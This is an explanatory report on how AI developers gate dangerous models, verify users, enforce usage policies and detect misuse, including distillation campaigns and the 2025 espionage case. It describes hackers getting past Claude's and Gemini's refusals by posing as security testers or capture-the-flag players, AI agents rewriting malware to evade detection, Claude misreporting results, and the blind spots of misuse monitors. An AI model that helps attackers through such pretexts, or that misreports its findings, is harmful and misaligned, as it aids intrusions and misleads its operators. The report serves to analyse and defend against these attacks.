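A customer can also lie. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they did this for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

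MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training material. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

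The companies reached Claude through commercial resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic programmer might make in a few weeks, so someone checking one account at a time would have seen little wrong. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which shared payment methods and internet addresses and sent near-identical prompts at coordinated times. The ownership rule therefore failed to keep the companies out when the accounts were opened, and Anthropic identified them later from patterns of use.

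These are Anthropic's own figures, and Anthropic competes with the three companies and campaigns for chip export controls. It described the kinds of evidence it had and said other companies had corroborated some of it, but it did not publish the records. The figures also cover only the accounts it caught. Anthropic also argues that the rapid progress of such laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. A count of exchanges can't establish that, because it doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

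Anthropic responded by improving its detection and sharing technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which fraudsters had used most. In autumn 2026, it banned reselling and pooling access. Under such a ban, reselling is itself a breach, so a developer can close a reseller's account without first proving who was behind it.

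Identity checks are another response to fraud, though Anthropic also uses them for other purposes. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that from July 8 some users with flagged accounts might have to upload a passport or driving licence and a selfie as part of an appeal. Persona, an outside company, runs the checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona accepts only original government documents, and that Anthropic may still ban someone after verification, for example for opening the account in an unsupported location. A passport is good evidence that a real person opened the account, but it doesn't show who employs that person or whether they have since rented the login to someone else. The checks also burden honest users, some of whom have objected to how long Persona keeps their data.

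### Withholding a model because it can hack

Anthropic based its other restrictions on what a model could do. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

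In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose them by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion does not test whether an organisation is trustworthy. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements before it got access.

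A week later Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters for dangerous requests, but only a small group could use Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those filters lifted. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, announced that Fable 5.2 is available to all users, while Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version, is available only to organisations and people who apply and pass a check. Both cost $8 per million input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For the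 cybersecurity tests, the document lists only the Mythos score.

### What a security worker has to prove

Security teams apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels of access since October 6, 2026. The table summarises the requirements in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Who may apply | Main evidence | Work it unlocks | Approved users |
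|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID, or a business's registration details; a description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of professional testing, such as certified staff, an accreditation or credit for finding a published flaw | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
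| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems; a review carried out with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Up to 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks. Applicants must also attest to their own security. For the upper two levels, they must attest to background checks on staff and logins that a fake website can't capture. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require such logins too and no longer allow API keys, the password-like codes that let a program use a model.

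An honest company with good security may still be refused access. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists other grounds for refusal, including the risk that a government could compel access and the risk that an organisation will pass the capability on. Anthropic is more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are meant to predict what will happen to the capability after a customer gets it, which identity documents don't show.

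Approval doesn't remove all limits. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it fails), mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. By default, it also keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, and it requires human review of automated warnings. However, organisations already exempt from data retention can stay exempt for internal work, which leaves Anthropic with no stored conversations to review if it later suspects misuse. Anthropic plans a system that would run automated monitoring on data held in the customer's own storage.

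### OpenAI's version

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in early 2026 and at first let in more people than Anthropic did. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to make defensive tools widely available with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to roughly 40 organisations. Users who passed OpenAI's strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on security work. In August, OpenAI divided its wider security programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red levels, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

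OpenAI now restricts access to its strongest security model more tightly. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on November 5, introduced a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within a researcher's limits. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", one step above its predecessor's "High" rating. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, in tests, the model reproduced 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity.

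At launch, OpenAI let only selected customers at the Daybreak Red level use GPT-6 Cyber, but it plans to extend access to all customers at that level. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* adds that these organisations must use single sign-on, which lets an employer control all its staff's logins in one place, and require a second proof of identity at login.

Individuals can apply for other Daybreak access, but they must verify their identity and register a physical security key with their OpenAI account. Existing users had until October 1, 2026, to meet these requirements. OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem when it decides what to unlock. The last criterion favors people who already have a reputation in the field.

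OpenAI faces the same difficulty as Anthropic with customers whose conversations it can't read. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI warned when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber that it might limit access for customers who don't let it keep any data and for those who use the model through another company's platform.

### One exploit, before and after verification

In both companies' programmes, the developer first tests what the model can do and, based on the results, blocks a type of request for everyone. It then checks individual customers, lifts part of the block for those who pass, and monitors what they do.

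OpenAI published an example using a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and offered a scanner that would show whether a site was vulnerable. When a user with Trusted Access made the same request, the same model built a vulnerable test server and a working exploit for it.

van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes this from the user's side. He writes a German blog on system administration, and in September a filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 in the middle of his session and passed the work to an older model. The filters read files, search results and anything else the model reads, so material that a user never wrote can set them off. He applied to the programme the same day and published a guide for others. Another security researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), went from blocked in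 the morning to approved in the afternoon.

That speed is good for defenders, but in a few hours the basic check can establish little more than that an applicant exists and has described a plausible job. Anthropic can't learn much from it about what the applicant will do later.

### How much the head start has achieved

The case for vetted access is that it gives organisations with early access time to find flaws in their own systems before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber five months after that prediction, though also under restrictions.

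By early June, the defenders who were Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The figure doesn't show how many had been repaired.

By June, Anthropic had concluded that the bottleneck was confirming, reporting and patching flaws, although many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches. A head start protects only the systems repaired before it ends, and giving more people access to Mythos would produce more reports for the same maintainers to read.

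In August Anthropic tried to let more people benefit from Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic put the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't use the scan to ask Mythos for an exploit, and a person must approve each repair. This makes the customer's identity less important, although a list of flaws in widely used open-source code could also help an attacker. Anthropic also created a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, for organisations that help to secure open-source software. Credits can pay for a model to draft a repair, but a volunteer still has to check it.

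### Who chooses the trusted defenders

Many security companies dislike depending on an AI company's approval. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these decisions, because it sells Claude Security. A rival can apply to build a product on Mythos if the product's users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

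Access hasn't been steadier when the government has made the choice. Within a week of Mythos 5's launch, the US government used export-control powers to suspend all access to it and to Fable 5. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*, reported that more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter against the suspension, citing foreign competition and the need to repair networks. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to US organisations that the government had approved.

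The government's own defenders also had trouble getting and keeping access. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that the US agency responsible for civilian cyberdefence got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, two months after Glasswing began. Later that month, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 when the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. A company's list at least required fewer offices to agree.

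Small defenders have a different complaint. Large companies rely on open-source code whose maintainers often have no security budget. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that checking customers' identities protects businesses that can afford the contracts and leaves independent maintainers "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools". This is a fair criticism of GPT-6 Cyber's launch, but it applies less to Anthropic since October, because a maintainer with a paid account and a passport can now apply for Defense Access and use Mythos. Individuals still can't get Red Team Access, even if they are more skilled than researchers at large firms who have it. A small testing firm needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and a recent report or client reference to get it.

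### Stolen logins and trusted insiders

Attackers have good reason to target approved accounts. VKTR published a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. Security-research programmes were also among the most common routes for setting up false accounts in the distillation campaigns. Stronger logins make accounts harder to steal but do little to stop approved users from renting out their access. An employer that controls its staff's devices has a better chance of noticing such rentals than Anthropic does.

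Trusted people can also misuse their own access. Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members, about 200 organisations by June, into Specialized Access. With 25 users each, up to 5,000 people would have the fewest restrictions. Very few of them are likely to be criminals, but those few could do unusual damage because they would have inside knowledge of critical systems as well as the model. Background checks can rule out some of them, but Anthropic relies on each organisation to confirm that it has done the checks. After that, Anthropic has to notice a harmful request among thousands of legitimate ones that look much the same.

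## Usage policies and reports of misuse

Most people who use an AI model never apply for special access, and the developer's usage policy sets out what they may ask it to do. The policy is a published list of what customers may not do with the developer's models. Customers accept it as part of their contract and can lose their accounts if they break it. The policy is mostly a use-based rule, though a company writes it rather than a legislature.

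One problem Dean Ball raised about the EU's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A usage policy deals with this by regulating the user, who usually does have one. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, place almost the same ban on users, with the same exceptions for medicine and safety. OpenAI then has to find out what its users are doing.

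### Three clauses compared

The table compares OpenAI's text with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. The first row covers a purpose, the second a kind of output, and the third an activity allowed only for some users.

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | No general ban; forbids deception, fake personas and hidden sponsors | Forbids campaigning and lobbying | No general ban; forbids misleading claims about democratic processes, made to deceive |
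| Sexually explicit material | Forbidden to everyone | No general ban for adults; forbids sexual violence, non-consensual images and anything that sexualises children | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for education, science or art |
| Activities open to some users | Looking for security flaws, with the system owner's permission | National security and police work, with OpenAI's approval | No named group; exceptions depend on the value of the content |

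Suppose a volunteer asks a chatbot for a leaflet supporting a town council candidate, and every claim in it is true. On a plain reading, this breaks OpenAI's policy but neither of the others. To enforce its clause, OpenAI must know that the leaflet is for a real campaign and not a school exercise. Anthropic must know whether the claims are true and whether the leaflet hides who paid for it. The conversation may not include any of this information.

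A ban on a kind of output is easier to enforce than a ban on a purpose because a reviewer can read the output. But Google's example of explicit content is material created "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification", so a reviewer must still judge purpose.

The third clause depends on who the user is. Anthropic can check a security tester's credentials if the tester applies to its verification programme, but otherwise it must rely mostly on the tester's word. OpenAI can grant exceptions, each limited to an approved partner, use and set of conditions. Anthropic writes separate terms for some government customers.

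All three companies also attach duties to permitted uses. For example, a bank that uses Claude to recommend rejecting a loan must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the applicant that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim. Anthropic can't tell from the conversation whether the bank reviewed a recommendation, because the review happens outside it.

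OpenAI used to make developers submit their applications for review in advance, and in 2021 its rules specifically prohibited tools that generated tweets. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying on automated and manual monitoring instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks after that. Reviewing applications one by one would hardly have worked for a general-purpose product open to the public.

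### From refusal to ban

Developers start enforcing a usage policy by training the model to refuse requests that break it, which stops many casual attempts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example of the limits of refusal. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

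The next layer is classifiers, which automatically score requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic points out that a block does not by itself mean the user broke the policy. A hospital's security team can trigger the same filter as a ransomware gang, so the number of blocked requests does not measure how many violations occurred.

Staff then review some of what the software flags. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans of its developer service, followed by manual review of projects that consistently look suspicious. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says leads also come from intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators try to work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is.

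A developer that confirms a violation can act against the account. Anthropic may warn the user, or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. According to the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, Google sends a notice after a confirmed violation and may impose restrictions after repeated ones. Google and OpenAI let users appeal. The owner of a banned account may open another, as the resellers who served the distillation campaigns did thousands of times.

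Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports, which describe selected cases and help other companies recognise the people involved. These reports are the main public evidence of how criminals and governments misuse AI models.

### One hundred malicious conversations in 100 million

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It therefore catches 99 malicious conversations and also flags about 100,000 innocent ones:

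*share of alerts that are correct = 99 ÷ (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%*

The problem is the base rate, meaning how common malicious conversations are, rather than the detector. If one conversation in 100 were malicious, about 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of full-time work. Developers can add a second detector to shorten the queue. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, the queue would shrink to 98 malicious conversations and about 100 innocent ones. In practice the mistakes overlap, because both detectors flag a security tester's request for the same reason. Reviewers can get new information by comparing many conversations or accounts, which is how Anthropic found the distillation campaigns.

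The same arithmetic makes misuse hard to count. If the number of malicious conversations doubled to 200, alerts would rise by 99, or about 0.1%. If a software update raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, alerts would rise by about 10,000. Changes in the number of flagged requests would therefore mostly reflect changes in the detector.

A developer could try to subtract the false alarms:

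*estimated malicious conversations = (alerts − false-alarm rate × all conversations) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

This estimate is accurate only if the false-alarm rate is known almost exactly. Using a rate of 0.099% when the true rate is 0.1% would give about 1,100 malicious conversations instead of 100.

Cases that a person has confirmed are a better count, but they give only a minimum, which rises when the company hires more reviewers. The detection rate is also uncertain, because a developer can measure it on examples it already knows are malicious but not on attackers it has never noticed.

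### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-documented case of misuse. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful.

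The operators chose the targets. Their program, built around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, then divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave these to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

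The hackers got around Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing a client's defences. Each task they gave Claude also looked legitimate on its own. Google's threat researchers described a similar trick the same month. After the Gemini model refused to help a China-linked hacker, the hacker claimed to be playing in a "capture the flag" contest, in which players attack practice systems, and Gemini then helped.

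Neither an actor-based rule nor a use-based rule stopped the espionage at the start. Anthropic didn't offer Claude in China, and its policy forbade unauthorised hacking, but the hackers lied about who they were and what they were doing. Anthropic noticed them because the activity continued for so long. At its peak they sent thousands of requests, several every second, faster than any human tester could type. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities.

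Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. The 80–90% figure describes how the hackers divided the labour. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have breached without Claude. The hackers mostly used standard open-source tools. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

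### What Anthropic counted in 2026

Anthropic has also published figures on hacking more broadly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 of the accounts that the company banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorts their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Of these accounts, 574 had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a network.

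Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The team chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample was not random. Anthropic has also begun tuning its detectors to the methods associated with high scores, so next year's banned accounts may score higher even if misuse hasn't changed.

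Guru and colleagues calculate their score by adding three things: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the harm done or possible. Multiplying them, as in the formula for expected harm, would give zero for a user with no bad intent, and they wanted a score that still worked when intent was unclear. Their example is a novice who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting with a coding tool. Anthropic would want to know about that even though the user meant no harm. The tradeoff is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

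GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 of the catalogue's techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. It differed from these users in having a program that linked the techniques together, and the catalogue has no entry for such a program.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. A hacking group that Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North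 Africa. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) highlights an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

Another group, criminals who steal data and demand payment, used an AI access key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Checking the customer's identity would not have caught them, because the key belonged to a genuine customer.

Only one case, of distillation, involved Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that Anthropic's safeguards on those models work. The public could use Fable 5 for little more than two months of the period, and criminals may have kept using tools they had already built around cheaper models.

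### Influence operations with little AI in them

OpenAI's reports this year have concentrated more on scams and covert propaganda, and they describe cases without giving a total. One of the most revealing cases is the user who asked about Takaichi, whose ChatGPT account contained reports on an effort to silence critics of the Chinese government. The effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts, and one of those reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province. OpenAI banned the user's account, but the staff seem to have relied mainly on models they ran on their own computers, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

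Later cases followed a similar pattern. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described how AI-written posts led investigators to a supposed Israeli think tank whose website was full of copied academic work. In October, OpenAI banned two more groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines. The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see the group use its models to create campaign content. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original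 research by local employees who apparently didn't know who they were working for.

OpenAI nevertheless rated the Russian operation Category 5 for its reach, the first it had disrupted at that level. By contrast, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. YouTube videos from the campaign against Takaichi had single-digit views. In another operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. The number of AI-written posts is therefore a poor measure of how many people a campaign persuaded.

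The scale of the fraud cases is even harder to establish. OpenAI found one romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Those figures came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify them.

### How much of the misuse these reports could see

A case reaches the public only if the attacker uses that developer's model, the developer notices, and its staff decide to publish. The share of all attempts that ends up in one developer's reports is the product of three shares:

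*share reported = share on that service × share detected × share published*

Suppose 40% of misuse attempts took place on a developer's service, the developer detected 50% of those, and it reported 10% of the cases it detected. Its reports would then cover 2% of all attempts. These figures are invented, and no developer has published the real ones. A developer could calculate the share of its confirmed cases that it reports, but it can't see attempts on other services or count those it missed. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". They are the most notable and novel ones, so readers can learn little from them about the ordinary fraudster.

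Developers could estimate how many groups misuse AI models by comparing lists of the groups they have identified. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If OpenAI had identified 50 groups and Anthropic 40, with ten on both lists, the same method would suggest 50 × 40 ÷ 10 = 200 groups in all. Such overlaps occur. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to a group that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. But the method assumes that the two companies search independently, when in fact they share leads. It would also miss any group that runs only downloaded models, because the developers of those models cannot see how people use them.

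A developer can count flagged requests, banned accounts and confirmed cases in each category of abuse on its own service. These counts are most informative when the output itself breaks the rule, as with sexual images of children, which OpenAI reports to a national centre in the United States. They are much less informative when the harm depends on how someone uses the output. For example, a request to summarise a politician's speeches may come from a student or from someone preparing a smear. An attacker can also split a job between Claude and ChatGPT, so that neither company has the whole conversation.

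### The privacy objection

To detect more misuse, companies would have to look at more of what people type, including questions about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In the base-rate example, a company that read every flagged conversation would read about a thousand innocent ones for each malicious one. It would also have to store conversations long enough to review them, and thieves or a government might then obtain them. People who expect a stranger to read their questions, including people who need help, may stop asking.

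Developers reply that software screens conversations first and that staff see only a small fraction of them. In the example, 99.9% of innocent conversations would never reach a person. OpenAI promises to monitor with "privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes", and Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts they studied. The companies can also point to the espionage campaign. Without records of earlier requests, each request would have looked to Anthropic like an ordinary security test.

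That is a good argument for keeping some records for a limited time, but it doesn't settle who may read them. OpenAI's policy doesn't specify its privacy safeguards, and customers can't easily check whether staff follow them. By reading the ChatGPT account that exposed the Chinese operation, OpenAI learned how officials were harassing dissidents in China and abroad. But if one of those dissidents had used ChatGPT to draft a post and a detector had wrongly flagged it, OpenAI's staff could have read that too.

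## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses versions of Claude on its own systems, where Anthropic can't read what the military asks. Anthropic's limits on that use exist only in a contract. In early 2026 the two sides disagreed over those limits, and the Department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Two federal courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about whether the Department could do so.

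### The contract and the demand

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is the fullest account of the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon later gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

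The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one and let the Department analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which, roughly, AI chooses and attacks targets without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025 officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

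Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He made the formal designation on March 3.

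### The terms OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. According to its published account, OpenAI agreed to the use of its models for "all lawful purposes" and set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits relied heavily on existing law and Department policy. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work.

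Existing policy restricts autonomous weapons less than Anthropic's terms did. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always mean that a person approves each target. But OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff. If these measures work as described, OpenAI has weaker limits than Anthropic had but a better chance of noticing when someone breaks them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the work his company had lost.

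### Who decides which uses are acceptable

Anthropic's two limits were use-based rules. "Any lawful use" is in practice an actor-based rule, despite its wording, because it lets a lawful public authority choose the uses. The Department's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, and outsiders may never see their reasoning on classified work.

The two sides were therefore arguing only about uses that the law allows and Anthropic forbade. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If he was right, the contract would have forbidden nothing the Department then planned to do, and the remaining disagreement was over who would decide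 what was allowed if those plans changed.

The government argues that voters, Congress and the courts can hold officials to account for military decisions, while a software supplier answers mainly to its owners. Officers also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled its leaders proposing in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to approve one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The problem also grows with the number of suppliers, because a weapons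 system with ten suppliers could have ten different lists of forbidden uses.

Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic had based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. He also argued that AI makes surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may be able to buy phone-location records from a data broker without a warrant. It never had enough analysts to study everyone in those records, but a model could write a profile of each person. Anthropic offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

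The government's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and Judge Lin agreed that the Department may choose whichever supplier it likes. The argument is a much weaker reason to tell other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

### A label meant for saboteurs

One of the two laws Hegseth used, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, dates from a 2010 effort to protect military computer systems from tampering. It defines a supplier as a supply chain risk if an adversary might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. The Department's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. The rule is actor-based and its purpose is similar to that of the export-control lists of foreign parties, and Hegseth applied it to an American developer with a Top Secret clearance.

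Michael wrote the four-page memo that justified the label while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He complained that it insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press and had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle.

Anthropic answered the last point with unrebutted evidence that a delivered model doesn't change, that Anthropic can't access it, and that the Department tests and approves each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. But it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its argument rested only on its distrust of the company.

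Officials' other actions are hard to reconcile with that distrust. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the same model he later called a risk. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In court the government described a far narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers said the section 3252 label would not stop a defence contractor from using Claude for its other customers, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. By then, more than 100 businesses had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the announcement, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in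 2026.

### Two laws and two rulings

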